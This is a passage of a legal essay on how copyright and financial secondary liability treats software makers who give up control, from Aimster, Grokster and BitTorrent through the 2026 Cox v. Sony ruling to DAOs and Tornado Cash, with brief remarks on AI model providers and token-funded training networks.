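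The Seventh Circuit appeals court agreed with the result in June 2003. Posner wrote for the court that wilful blindness is knowledge, and compared Deep to a drug trafficker who pretended to be busy under the bonnet of his car during the sale. He added that selling encryption does not make a company liable, because privacy is valuable and AOL was testing an encrypted messaging service for business customers, but that encryption did not protect a company that would have been liable without it.

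Posner also replaced the Ninth Circuit's reading of Sony. A service's capacity for lawful use was no longer enough to protect it, and courts had to estimate how much of its actual use was lawful. Even a service with substantial lawful uses might have to show that preventing most of the infringement would have been disproportionately expensive. A company that made itself unable to see infringement would have to explain how this benefited its customers. Deep offered no evidence that using encryption Aimster itself could not see through had improved the service or saved money.

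Aimster's defence was too weak to test this rule properly. Princeton CITP's *Aimster Loses* notes that the company apparently presented no evidence of lawful use. A better-prepared defendant with business customers might have won. The Seventh Circuit also left vicarious liability undecided and doubted whether failing to remove the encryption would establish it.

### The 2004 ruling for Grokster and Morpheus

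Film and music companies sued the businesses behind Kazaa, Grokster and Morpheus in October 2001. In April 2003 a California trial court ruled for Grokster and Morpheus. The judge's central finding was that if either company closed and switched off all its computers, its users could go on sharing files with little or no interruption, which was not true of Napster.

The Ninth Circuit affirmed the ruling in 2004. It accepted that as little as a tenth of the use might be lawful, but on networks this large that still meant hundreds of thousands of lawful exchanges. Sony therefore protected the companies unless they knew of specific infringing files when they could still act on that knowledge. Neither company could remove a file or block a user, so a notice from a record company always came too late for them to act on it. Giblin observes that the knowledge element could not be met as long as the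 companies kept those designs.

On supervision, the plaintiffs argued that the companies could have altered their software to filter out copyrighted songs. The court held that the power to upgrade software on someone else's computer was irrelevant, and that ignoring infringement was not a separate ground of liability. In 2001 the same court had written that ignoring detectable infringement for profit "gives rise to liability" (quoted on the University of Oregon page). The two statements are consistent only because Napster, unlike these companies, could have blocked its users.

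Giblin and the law professor Alfred Yen, whom she quotes, object that this reversed the incentive. They would expect the law to be hardest on a network that leaves infringement unchecked and easiest on one that keeps some means of preventing it. The Ninth Circuit instead penalised the company that kept control and excused those that gave it up, even where they could have reduced infringement cheaply. In Giblin's view, the judges never asked why the companies lacked control, and so treated a deliberate choice as if it were unavoidable.

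The critics are right about the incentive, but every alternative has drawbacks. A duty to keep control could apply to e-mail programs and much other useful software whose makers cannot monitor their users. Posner worried that the record companies' preferred rule might shut down AOL's messaging service. Zittrain compared the Seventh Circuit's approach to making a video recorder's manufacturer remove the record button. The trial judge in the Grokster case thought Congress was better placed to decide. The Supreme Court set aside the 2004 decision a year later because the companies had encouraged infringement.

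A judge in an AI case faces the same choice. The provider of a hosted model is in much the same position as Napster, while a company that has published a model's weights is closer to Sony after it had sold a video recorder. Publishing the weights removes most of the company's liability if liability depends only on control at the time of the harm, but removes less if the court also asks, as Posner did, whether the company had a good reason to give up control.

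### Wu's programmer as tax lawyer

Wu compares the programmers of these networks to tax lawyers. A tax lawyer rearranges a client's affairs to fall outside a statute without changing it, and a programmer can do the same with the behaviour of millions of people at once. Wu calls this avoidance and contrasts it with change, such as lobbying for a different law.

Wu's model predicts that people will invest in avoidance when

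B > (C − E) + M

where B is the benefit of breaking the rule, C the expected penalty, E the amount by which avoidance reduces that penalty and M the cost of avoidance. In Wu's example, a driver gains $50 from speeding and faces a 20% chance of a $500 fine. The expected penalty is $100, so the driver obeys. A $40 radar detector that removes any chance of being caught changes the sum. The driver now speeds and comes out $10 ahead. If the detector cost $60, the driver would go back to obeying.

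For file-sharing networks, much of M was lost performance. Early Gnutella offered strong legal protection but sacrificed a lot of speed and stability. Encryption added little to M but reduced the expected penalty much less than Deep had hoped. FastTrack made the best trade-off of the three, because supernodes restored most of the speed without giving the companies an index. Wu describes it as a balance between suability and scalability, the capacity of a network to keep working as it grows.

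The model also explains why listeners turned to software while the record companies turned to Congress. Suppose a campaign to repeal the speed limit costs $100,000 and there are 100,000 drivers. Repeal would be well worth $1 to each driver, but each would rather let the others pay. Avoiding the law takes no cooperation, because anyone who buys a radar detector or downloads Kazaa benefits immediately. Scattered groups therefore tend to avoid laws, while organised groups try to change them. The American record industry's trade association increased its annual budget from about $15 million in 1995 to $44 million in 2001.

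Wu thought copyright was unusually vulnerable to programmers because it relied on gatekeepers and because the public saw little wrong with copying. In a survey from 2000, 78% of people who downloaded music did not regard it as stealing. File sharers could also rely on everybody else to keep buying records, which paid for new music. Wu thought few other areas of law had comparable weaknesses, so he did not expect programmers to defeat the law in general.

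AI developers would also face a much larger M. Two programmers wrote Gnutella in two weeks, and the songs people shared on it already existed. But somebody has to train a powerful AI model before anyone can share it. Far fewer people can afford to train one than can write a file-sharing program, and those who can afford it usually have assets worth suing for.

### Whether the law caused the designs

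By Giblin's own dates, Gnutella and Kazaa were released before the Ninth Circuit's Napster ruling of February 2001, which she describes as a roadmap for avoiding liability that later developers followed. Gnutella appeared in March 2000, three months after the suit against Napster and before any court had ruled on Napster's liability. Giblin dates Kazaa's release to July 2000, while Wu puts the creation of FastTrack late that year. The favourable rulings of 2003 and 2004 may have rewarded developers for giving up control, but they came too late to have prompted either design.

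The lawsuit against Napster could itself have pushed developers toward decentralised designs. They could read the complaint, and the Sony rule was already 16 years old. Wu calls Gnutella a deliberate attempt to create a network that nobody could sue, and quotes Gene Kan, who developed Gnutella software after its release. Kan wrote that the record industry was making programmers think about the legal consequences of their inventions, and that Gnutella now looked like a better idea than Napster. But Kan also dismissed earlier systems as "centralized and boring", an objection unrelated to copyright. Engineers had admired decentralised networks for years before the lawsuit, and e-mail and the discussion system Usenet already passed messages between independent servers.

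Gnutella's flat structure is some evidence of a legal motive, because it served users badly. A designer who cared only about finding songs would have kept some hierarchy, and Gnutella's developers did add one after the crash, giving extra duties to computers with fast connections. Wu thought some of their later changes, such as blocking people who shared nothing, might make the developers easier to sue, but they went ahead anyway. However, a programmer who enjoyed building a network of equals, or who failed to foresee the traffic, could have produced the original design without considering legal liability.

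The case for a legal motive is stronger for FastTrack. Its designers restored hierarchy among the users' computers but kept the song index off the company's own. This made legal sense, but it also made financial sense, since Napster had to keep adding servers while Kazaa used its users' computers. The legal motive is clearest for Deep, who explained the legal advantage of encryption to a newspaper and could not show in court any other advantage of hiding the traffic from his own company.

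Kazaa's and Grokster's choice of location, like their design, suggests that they were trying to avoid liability. Kazaa's parent company was incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific state that Wu describes as noted for having no copyright law, and Grokster kept its servers on the Caribbean island of Nevis. A small island has no obvious technical advantage for a company whose users are mostly far away, though low taxes might explain the choice of Vanuatu. The original Dutch company, Kazaa BV, did not defend the American case and was a shell with no relevant assets by the time the court entered judgment against it. Morpheus stayed in the United States and relied on its design alone to avoid liability. It moved to the more decentralised Gnutella network in 2002, during the lawsuit, but only because the licensing dispute had shut it out of FastTrack.

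Two programmers at an AOL subsidiary wrote Gnutella in secret. AOL, which was about to merge with the record-label owner Time Warner, withdrew the program almost at once. By then people had downloaded thousands of copies, and within days other programmers, who had much less to lose than AOL, had published code that worked with the same network.

Court orders had a more visible effect on users than on designers. Gnutella collapsed in July 2000, just after the first order against Napster, when thousands of worried Napster users tried to switch at once. Napster closed a year later, and by the end of 2001 between two and four million people were using FastTrack at any given time.

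## File sharing from the Grokster ruling to the Cox ruling, 2005 to 2026

In June 2005 the US Supreme Court unanimously set aside a 2004 appeals court decision in favour of Grokster and StreamCast, the company behind Morpheus. The appeals court had excused both companies because they held no index of songs and could not block users. The Supreme Court looked at what the companies had intended, and did not decide whether the appeals court's reasoning was right.

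### Liability for encouraging infringement

The Court borrowed the inducement rule from patent law. Under this rule, a company that distributes a product in order to promote copyright infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, if its statements or other active steps show that purpose. The company can be liable even if it does not know of any particular file and cannot remove one, so getting rid of the index is no defence.

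Giblin describes the evidence that persuaded the justices. Both companies had pursued Napster's former users, and Grokster had apparently taken its name from Napster. Neither company had tried to develop a filter. Both earned more from advertising as people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing. The Court said that neither the missing filters nor the revenue would have been enough alone. Computer scientist Edward Felten thought the revenue was poor evidence of intent, because almost any software business earns more when people use its product more.

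The inducement rule was a compromise between justices who disagreed about how far the 1984 Sony ruling protected companies like Grokster, so they left in place the appeals court's view that Grokster and StreamCast had neither materially contributed to the infringement nor been able to supervise it. The Court may also have made vicarious liability easier to avoid. Under earlier rulings, a company that could supervise an infringer and profited from the infringement was liable even if it had tried to prevent the infringement. The Supreme Court described vicarious liability as profiting from infringement "while declining to exercise a right to stop or limit it". Alfred Yen reads this as excusing any company that uses whatever control it has, however little.

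After the Grokster ruling, a programmer could still avoid the older forms of liability through design, and could avoid liability for inducement by not encouraging infringement. Tim Wu assigned the decision to the "Miss Manners" school of jurisprudence, because he thought the companies had lost for being brazen.

### The fate of the companies

Grokster settled in November 2005. StreamCast fought on until September 2006, when a court ruled against it without a trial. The companies behind the BearShare and eDonkey programs also settled that year, BearShare's for $30 million. LimeWire's owner, Lime Group, was the last major commercial company to hold out, and a federal court in New York found it liable for inducement too.

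BearShare and LimeWire both used Gnutella, a network that nobody operated. This did not protect their owners, because liability for inducement depends on a company's own conduct, not its control over the network. But the network could outlive the companies, since anyone could write another program that connected to it.

Kazaa's owner, Sharman, was registered in Vanuatu, but this gave it little protection because its managers worked in Sydney, within reach of an Australian court. Universal Music's Australian company sued there, and in 2005 the Federal Court held Kazaa's owners liable for authorising their users' infringement, the Australian counterpart of secondary liability. They settled the following year. Sharman guarded its software so closely that, even at the end of the trial, the court was not entirely convinced it had seen the real source code.

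### What the software counts can show

Although the companies left, other programmers kept writing file-sharing software. Giblin searched SourceForge, a website that hosts open-source projects, and found 2,180 file-sharing projects on 24 October 2007. By 23 December 2008 there were 3,502, an increase of 61% in 14 months. BigChampagne, a media measurement company, estimated that about 9.35 million people were sharing files at any one time in 2007.

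These figures are evidence that file sharing survived the lawsuits, but not that the Grokster ruling increased it. Giblin made both counts after the ruling, so they can't be used to determine whether growth had sped up. She acknowledges that there are no reliable statistics on the number of programs available since Napster. SourceForge's other categories may also have grown quickly. If its e-mail or accounting projects increased by 61% over the same 14 months, copyright law would be an unlikely explanation for the growth in file sharing.

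Project counts are also a poor measure of use, since an abandoned student exercise counts as much as a program with millions of users. Giblin searched separately for BitTorrent projects in October 2007 and found only 206, yet estimates from that year put BitTorrent at 55% to 75% of global internet traffic. Most of the other projects may have had very few users.

The BigChampagne figure is better evidence that demand survived. It is more than twice FastTrack's audience in late 2001, but FastTrack was only one network, and many more homes had fast connections by 2007.

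### Four assumptions from the physical world

Giblin argues that file sharing persisted because judges had developed secondary liability in disputes over physical goods and places, and then applied four assumptions from those disputes to software.

The liability rules were based on the assumption that physical limits bind everyone. The organiser of a flea market can close a stall that sells pirated records, and would find it hard to run the market without that power, so control was a reasonable sign of responsibility. But a programmer can create the software equivalent of a flea market and leave out the power to close stalls.

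Judges also assumed that technology for distributing copies is expensive to build. Printing presses and video recorders have to be made in factories, so judges expected their makers to want a profit and to keep their methods secret from competitors. When these assumptions hold, only a few companies can supply the technology, and each has enough money to be worth suing. Closing one also removes its product from the market.

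None of this has to be true of software. In 2004 Felten published a working 15-line file-sharing program to show how hard such programs would be to regulate. Other programmers soon wrote shorter ones, at least one of them in six lines, and some universities assigned writing such a program as coursework. Volunteers maintained programs such as MUTE for years with no apparent revenue, and many published their code for others to copy and improve.

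In iTnews' *How litigation only spurred on P2P file sharing*, Giblin writes that the inducement rule worked against companies like Kazaa's owner, which had spent heavily, sought profits and kept its code secret. Hobbyists who sold no advertising and promised no free films gave courts little evidence of bad intent. They also designed their software so that they neither knew about nor controlled users' infringement, and so escaped every form of secondary liability.

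This convincingly explains why the lawsuits failed to stop people writing the software. Giblin also describes the growth as a direct result of the Court's mistaken assumptions, but her evidence for that is weaker. A rule's failure to deter hobbyists does not give them a reason to start programming, and she describes several motives unrelated to the law, including the enjoyment of solving a puzzle and outdoing a Princeton professor. Closing the commercial services could have driven their users to the volunteers' programs, in which case liability would have changed who supplied the software even if it did not increase the number of programs.

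### BitTorrent

BitTorrent, the most important file-sharing technology of the period, appeared before the Grokster ruling. Bram Cohen, an unemployed programmer, developed it in 2002 so that fans of jam bands could lawfully exchange very large files.

Someone who wants to share a concert recording uses BitTorrent software to divide it into small pieces and create a torrent file, which lists the pieces in order but contains none of the music. The user posts this file on a website. When other people open it, their computers contact a tracker, a server that records who is sharing the concert and which pieces they have. Each computer requests the rarest pieces first, so that none disappears when somebody goes offline. It also passes on the pieces it has, giving priority to computers that send something in return.

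Suppose 1,000 people want a one-gigabyte recording. A central server would have to send 1,000 gigabytes. With BitTorrent, the person who first shared the recording might send little more than one gigabyte, because the downloaders can supply one another with the rest. Popular files therefore download faster. BitTorrent also favours users who share, which reduces the free riding that had been a problem on Gnutella.

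Giblin points out that BitTorrent did not require the sacrifice in performance that Wu had expected programmers to make to avoid liability. The software's maker does not need to run an index or a tracker and has no power over the exchanges, yet the system is extremely efficient. In Wu's formula, the cost of avoidance, M, is close to zero. But this makes BitTorrent poor evidence that liability shapes design, because an engineer with no concern about copyright might have chosen the same structure.

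Other evidence suggests that Cohen was not trying to help people infringe. His design made it easy for copyright owners to identify the people exchanging a file, and he called people who used it to infringe "patently stupid". His company tried to keep infringing files out of its own search results. Businesses also found lawful uses for BitTorrent. Twitter used it to cut the time needed to send new code to its servers from 40 minutes to 12 seconds. Infringement still dominated public use. In a sample of 1,000 torrent files, researchers linked to the University of Ballarat in Australia classed 89% as definitely infringing, although critics questioned their method.

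Liability may have influenced later changes more. A legal or technical problem with one tracker could interrupt many downloads. In May 2005, a month before the Grokster ruling, BitTorrent's developers released a version in which users' own computers could do the tracker's work. The Pirate Bay, a Swedish website that made infringing files easy to find, switched off its tracker in 2009 and said that users would gain speed and stability without a central point. Those reasons are technical, but the change also removed a target for lawsuits.

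BitTorrent split Napster's functions among several parties. The software's maker could be hard to hold liable, but a torrent website was still a central point, so its operator remained an obvious defendant.

### From file sharing to licensed services

After 2007, copyright owners largely stopped suing software makers and instead pressed internet providers to police their subscribers. File sharing also appears to have fallen as a share of internet traffic. One estimate from 2007 put it at up to 90% of global traffic. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, cites evidence from a case about infringement in 2013 and 2014 that it made up 13% of traffic on the network of Cox Communications, an American internet provider.

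The two figures do not measure the same thing, because the 2007 figure was an upper estimate for the whole world, while the Cox figure covered a single American company. File sharing's share of traffic can also fall without any drop in file sharing, if people start watching much more video online. The record companies' own expert in the Cox case testified that lawful streaming of music, films and television also uses a lot of data.

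Licensed music services such as Spotify run on central servers and can close a user's account, as Napster could. They can accept this control because record companies have agreed to the use of their music. Kazaa had no such permission, and its designers gave up central control. The success of licensed streaming shows that an industry can return to central designs when it has a lawful way to meet the same demand.

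### Cox v. Sony

Unlicensed sharing remained common enough for the record companies to sue Cox, which had about six million subscribers. The companies had hired MarkMonitor, whose software detected infringing files and traced them to internet addresses. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years.

Cox warned subscribers after repeated infringement notices, then suspended their service, and considered disconnecting them permanently after 13 notices. It disconnected only 32 people for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it.

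A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. In 2024 an appeals court rejected vicarious liability because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. It upheld contributory liability because Cox had continued to serve subscribers it knew were infringing.

All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), decided on 25 March. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe copyright. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. A provider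 is not liable merely for knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it.

Ochoa points out that both grounds already existed, and that only the exclusion of all others is new. For more than 50 years, appeals courts had also imposed liability on those who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Napster faced that rule in 2001. The rule gave companies a reason to avoid learning what their users did, or to give up the power to intervene.

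A company now gains much less by doing either. Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, welcomes the ruling and explains the change by comparing Cox with Sony. The Court had protected Sony, which had no continuing relationship with the people who bought its video recorders, and it has now also protected Cox, which could monitor and disconnect its customers.

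Wu's model can illustrate the difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company expects to pay $10 million in contributory damages if it keeps control of its users' accounts and $2 million if it gives up control. Redesigning the service to give up control would cost $5 million, so the company would save $3 million overall. If the Cox ruling reduces the expected damages to $2 million in either case, redesigning would lose the company $5 million.

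The record companies dropped similar suits against Verizon and Altice within weeks, according to Van der Sar in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*. RCN, another provider, said their suit against it was the last of its kind.

Lower courts have read the ruling less broadly in other settings. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a photographer's claim that Twitter, now X, had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. The judge let the case continue, partly because Cox had at least discouraged infringement. Another judge let authors proceed against the chipmaker Nvidia over scripts that allegedly served only to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. Both judges had to assume the allegations were true, so neither decision establishes liability. But if other courts follow the Twitter decision,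 receiving notices will again create some legal risk.

### What control still costs

Vicarious liability requires neither knowledge nor intent, and the Supreme Court left it alone. Control therefore has different consequences depending on the claim.

| Claim | What the copyright owner must prove | Whether giving up control helps the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Inducement | Active encouragement of infringement | Rarely; a failure to filter can support other evidence of intent |
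| Tailored service | No substantial lawful use | No |
| Vicarious liability | Power to supervise and direct profit from infringement | Yes, because the claim fails without that power |

Most courts treat the ability to close an account as power to supervise. Ochoa therefore thinks Cox would probably have been vicariously liable if the record companies had proved direct profit. They could not, because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. A service that relies on advertising may face a greater risk of liability, since infringing material can attract a larger audience, as it did for Napster. Such a company could protect itself by giving up control, but it might also be protected if it kept control and charged a flat fee.

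In November 2025, DISH Network, an American pay-television company, won a $41.85 million default judgment against Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian company that rents out servers. DISH had accused it of ignoring more than 500 notices about pirated programmes. Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that in autumn 2026 a federal judge in Seattle refused to reopen the case in light of the Cox ruling. The judge found that vicarious liability was enough to support the judgment, regardless of how the ruling had changed contributory liability.

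Enforcing the judgment was harder. DISH said it had found at least 176 further instances of pirated programming on Virtual Systems' servers in about three months. The company lost its place in a Seattle data centre because of the court order, according to its lawyer. But it also had data centres in Kyiv, and it continued to tell customers on its website that Ukraine was more tolerant of copyright breaches. Operating from abroad gave it more protection than registration in Vanuatu had given Kazaa.

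### Justice Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for herself and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but objected to the majority's rule. In 1998 Congress had offered internet providers a safe harbour from liability if they adopted a reasonable policy for disconnecting repeat infringers. Sotomayor argued that under the majority's rule providers no longer need this protection and so have little reason to meet its conditions. A provider could knowingly sell a new connection to a customer who had lost the previous one after years of piracy, without becoming liable. Cox's lawyer conceded that the safe harbour would do nothing under the rule the Court adopted.

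Thomas replied that Congress had created a defence to liability and had not made providers liable for serving known infringers. His reply answers the legal argument but does not restore the incentive. In Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, the law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat concludes that internet providers are "no longer an efficient choke point". They are still technically able to disconnect people, but they are much less useful as gatekeepers.

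Sotomayor's objection applies less to companies that store files for their users. Ochoa expects them to keep removing infringing files on request, because they can still face direct or vicarious liability, and the safe harbour protects them from both. Even an internet provider has some reason to send warnings, since the Court treated Cox's warnings as evidence that it had not encouraged infringement.

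Sotomayor would have let courts apply the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a judge can sometimes infer intent when a defendant is nearly certain what a customer will do. In her analysis, Cox was not liable because an internet address may identify a household or a whole university residence, but not the person infringing. Her approach would keep more pressure on providers to act, but it would also make them safer if they did not know exactly who was using a connection, which would give them a reason to avoid finding out.

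Congress could avoid that problem by requiring providers to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that Congress could investigate whether providers stop following the safe harbour's rules and, if they do, make some of those rules compulsory.

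## Blockchain software with no operator, 2018 to 2026

Kazaa's owners kept no index of songs, but they still had to supply the program and update it. Blockchain programmers can give up even that control. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers store and update together, so no single owner can rewrite it. Some blockchains, notably Ethereum, also hold programs called smart contracts, which run automatically when certain conditions are met. A lending program, for instance, might hold a borrower's collateral and sell it if its price falls too far. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) distinguishes smart contracts that their operators can update or disconnect from those that nobody can alter. Even the programmer who wrote an unalterable contract cannot stop it while the blockchain keeps running.

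A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) manages software of this kind through votes. People buy its tokens, which are tradable digital units, and usually get votes in proportion to their holdings. They might vote to change the code, if it can still be changed, or to spend money from a shared treasury. A DAO can operate without registering as a company or appointing directors, so a plaintiff may not know whom to sue.

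### The Hinman test

Anyone who sells securities, such as shares, to the American public must generally register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A buyer of unregistered securities can sue for a refund. In a 1946 case, buyers owned strips of land in orange groves, and a company tended the trees. The Supreme Court held that an investment is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others.

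In June 2018 William Hinman, who ran the SEC's corporation finance division, applied this reasoning to tokens. McDermott's *SEC Director Speech About Blockchain Token Sales* quotes his view that a token "all by itself is not a security". He thought its status depended on how the seller offered it and what buyers could reasonably expect. Once a network was sufficiently decentralised, buyers would no longer rely on a particular group to make it succeed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Latham & Watkins Discusses SEC Official's Analysis of Digital Assets as Securities* (2018) explains that a token first sold as a security could therefore stop being one. Hinman was giving a personal opinion that did not bind the SEC.

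The speech gave companies that had sold tokens a reason to hand over control of their networks. According to the unofficial website SEC Tokenization, projects typically started under a central team, sold tokens under an exemption from registration, spent two to five years dispersing control, and then claimed that the token was no longer a security. This generalisation is weak evidence of how many projects followed the pattern or why. The website also says that the SEC had no procedure for confirming that a network was decentralised enough, so each project had to judge for itself and risk a lawsuit. Such a vague test may encourage founders to make their projects look decentralised while keeping most of the votes.

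### Ooki DAO

A founder of bZeroX openly stated a legal motive for decentralising. From 2019 the company ran a trading platform on Ethereum where people could bet on digital currency prices with borrowed money. It held administrator keys that let it change the code, suspend trading and move users' funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO, which ran the platform in the same way.

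The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued the DAO a year later. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) quotes what a founder told the platform's community before the transfer. He said that people across the industry were receiving legal notices, and that when regulators asked bZeroX to comply, it would be able to do little because "we've given it all to the community".

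His statement is unusually good evidence because he made it to supporters before any dispute with the CFTC had reached court. But he wanted to avoid regulation, including a duty to check customers' identities, and said nothing about damages for injured people. The transfer also changed legal control of the platform much more than its technology.

The DAO did not protect the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, from liability. They and their company settled for $250,000 on the day the CFTC sued the DAO. The CFTC (2022) held the two men responsible for the company's violations because they had controlled it, and for the DAO's violations because they were active members.

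The CFTC could find nobody to accept the lawsuit on the DAO's behalf. With the court's permission, it instead posted the papers in the help chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website, according to Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*. Nobody came to defend the case. In Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment company Grayscale, explained that anyone who appeared might be identified as a member and become personally liable.

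Judge William Orrick ruled for the CFTC in June 2023. He reasoned that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group that acts together without forming a company, and that the commodities statute applies to associations (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*, 2023). Its token holders controlled the keys and could therefore control the platform. He imposed a penalty of $643,542 for three violations and banned further ones. He also ordered the website removed, which he thought might be the only way to give the ban any effect. The order also bound companies providing the site's hosting or domain name (CFTC, 2023). The court thus relied on these gatekeepers to enforce its order, although closing a website does not remove a smart contract from Ethereum.

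The ruling has limited weight as precedent because the judge had to accept the CFTC's factual allegations as true. The judge also imposed the penalty on the DAO rather than on named token holders.

The CFTC had defined the DAO's members as the token holders who voted. Commissioner Mersinger (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, objected that this was arbitrary. If one token holder voted on a proposal unrelated to the DAO's violations and another abstained, she argued, only the voter could become personally liable for those violations. Token holders would then have a reason not to vote, even for a proposal to obey the law.

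Mersinger would have held Bean and Kistner liable for aiding and abetting, because they knew what the platform did and deliberately set up the DAO to continue it. This rule is better at discouraging evasion than liability based on membership, because founders can escape membership liability by giving away their tokens before the DAO does anything unlawful, but that does not undo the help they have already provided.

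### Lido DAO

Lido DAO pools its customers' ether, the currency of Ethereum, and earns rewards by using it to help verify transactions. It keeps 5% of the rewards. One founder lived in Cyprus, another in the Cocos Islands, and the third's whereabouts were apparently unknown. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued the DAO and four investment firms over the sale of unregistered securities.

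In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a company called Dolphin CL appeared in court to argue that Lido was autonomous software and that nobody could sue it. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this because, according to the complaint, Lido had a treasury, made decisions by vote and had hired more than 70 employees, which suggested an organisation run by people. He also observed that decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) seem designed, at least in part, to avoid legal liability.

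He relied on an old rule of partnership law. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even unintentionally. Unless they agree otherwise, each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts. If a court awards $10 million against a DAO with $1 million in its treasury, and the plaintiffs can find only one partner, that partner may have to pay the remaining $9 million despite holding only 10% of the tokens. The partner could then try to recover shares of it from the others, some of whom are anonymous.

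Chhabria let the claims proceed against three of the investment firms because the complaint plausibly alleged that they had taken part in running Lido. According to the complaint, Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total, and helped guide the project's development. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and announced that it would participate in governance. Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote for Lido to sell it more. Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because the complaint alleged little more than that the firm had bought tokens.

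As with Napster, keeping some control increased the risk of liability, so an investor who reads the ruling might buy tokens and never vote. But the ruling also gives members a reason to register the DAO as a limited liability entity, which would protect their personal assets and give plaintiffs a named defendant.

The judge decided only that the case could continue, and left open whether the partnership included just the founders, the large investors or every token holder. Other plaintiffs have used the same theory. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* cites *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, in which a different California court accepted that token holders in Ooki's predecessor might be partners. That case matters more for AI because it concerned negligence rather than securities registration.

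### Tornado Cash and the people who built it

Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, is a service that makes payments on Ethereum and other blockchains harder to trace. In August 2022 the US Treasury added it to a sanctions list, which prohibited Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025, *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*).

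Joseph Van Loon and other users challenged the sanctions. The statute allows the government to block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains that the trial court had deferred to the Treasury's broad definition of property and found that the DAO behind Tornado Cash had an interest in the smart contracts because they earned it revenue.

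The Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in November 2024. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code*, the court reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, and that nobody could own the unalterable contracts because nobody could control them or prevent others from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

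The ruling rewards programmers who give up control completely, because a contract that its operators can still change does not get the same protection. However, it rests on the meaning of one word in a sanctions statute, which Congress could amend. It also protected the software but not its developers.

Federal prosecutors had charged one of those developers, Roman Storm, in 2023. Before the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected his argument that a business must control customers' money to count as a money transmitter. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, which left prosecutors free to try him again on both.

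Storm's case tests the law further than Roman Sterlingov's. Sterlingov operated a similar service himself, and Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld his conviction. A jury convicted Storm even though he could no longer alter the central contracts of the service he had helped build.

### Use before and after the sanctions

The sanctions greatly reduced use of Tornado Cash, although nobody could switch it off. Cristodaro and colleagues counted its transactions on three blockchains from 2020 to June 2025. Before the sanctions, Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week. Within a month, activity on all three blockchains had fallen by more than 90%. The contracts that took the largest deposits lost the most business, and the number of new users also fell by more than 90%.

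*On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) estimates that daily deposits fell by about 83% after the sanctions, but finds that 487 addresses still deposited about $63 million in the following eight weeks, or nearly $130,000 each on average. Sanctions may have discouraged ordinary users more than determined criminals, though the address counts do not show who deposited the money.

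*On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* also tracked a second mixer, which had almost no deposits or withdrawals in July 2022 and a tiny increase in August, after the sanctions. So few people used it that it is a poor guide to how Tornado Cash would have fared without sanctions. The sanctions are still the most likely cause of Tornado Cash's decline, because its use fell abruptly in the same week on three separate blockchains, though other changes in the market may explain part of the decline. Intermediaries also contributed to the decline. Ethermine, the group of computer operators that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped processing them after the sanctions were announced.

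The effect seems to have outlasted the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues mention a limited recovery in their summary, but their detailed results show no clear rebound after the delisting. Their data end only three months later, which is too soon to rule one out.

### Networks that train AI

Some AI projects pay people in tokens for contributing computing power to a training run. None of these rulings concerned such a network, but the Lido reasoning could apply to one whose token holders choose which models to train, share a treasury and hope to profit from the results. Its founders and largest voters would be the most likely to count as partners. Someone who rents out a computer for a fixed fee looks more like a supplier. Someone who holds a few tokens without voting would be in much the same position as Robot Ventures.

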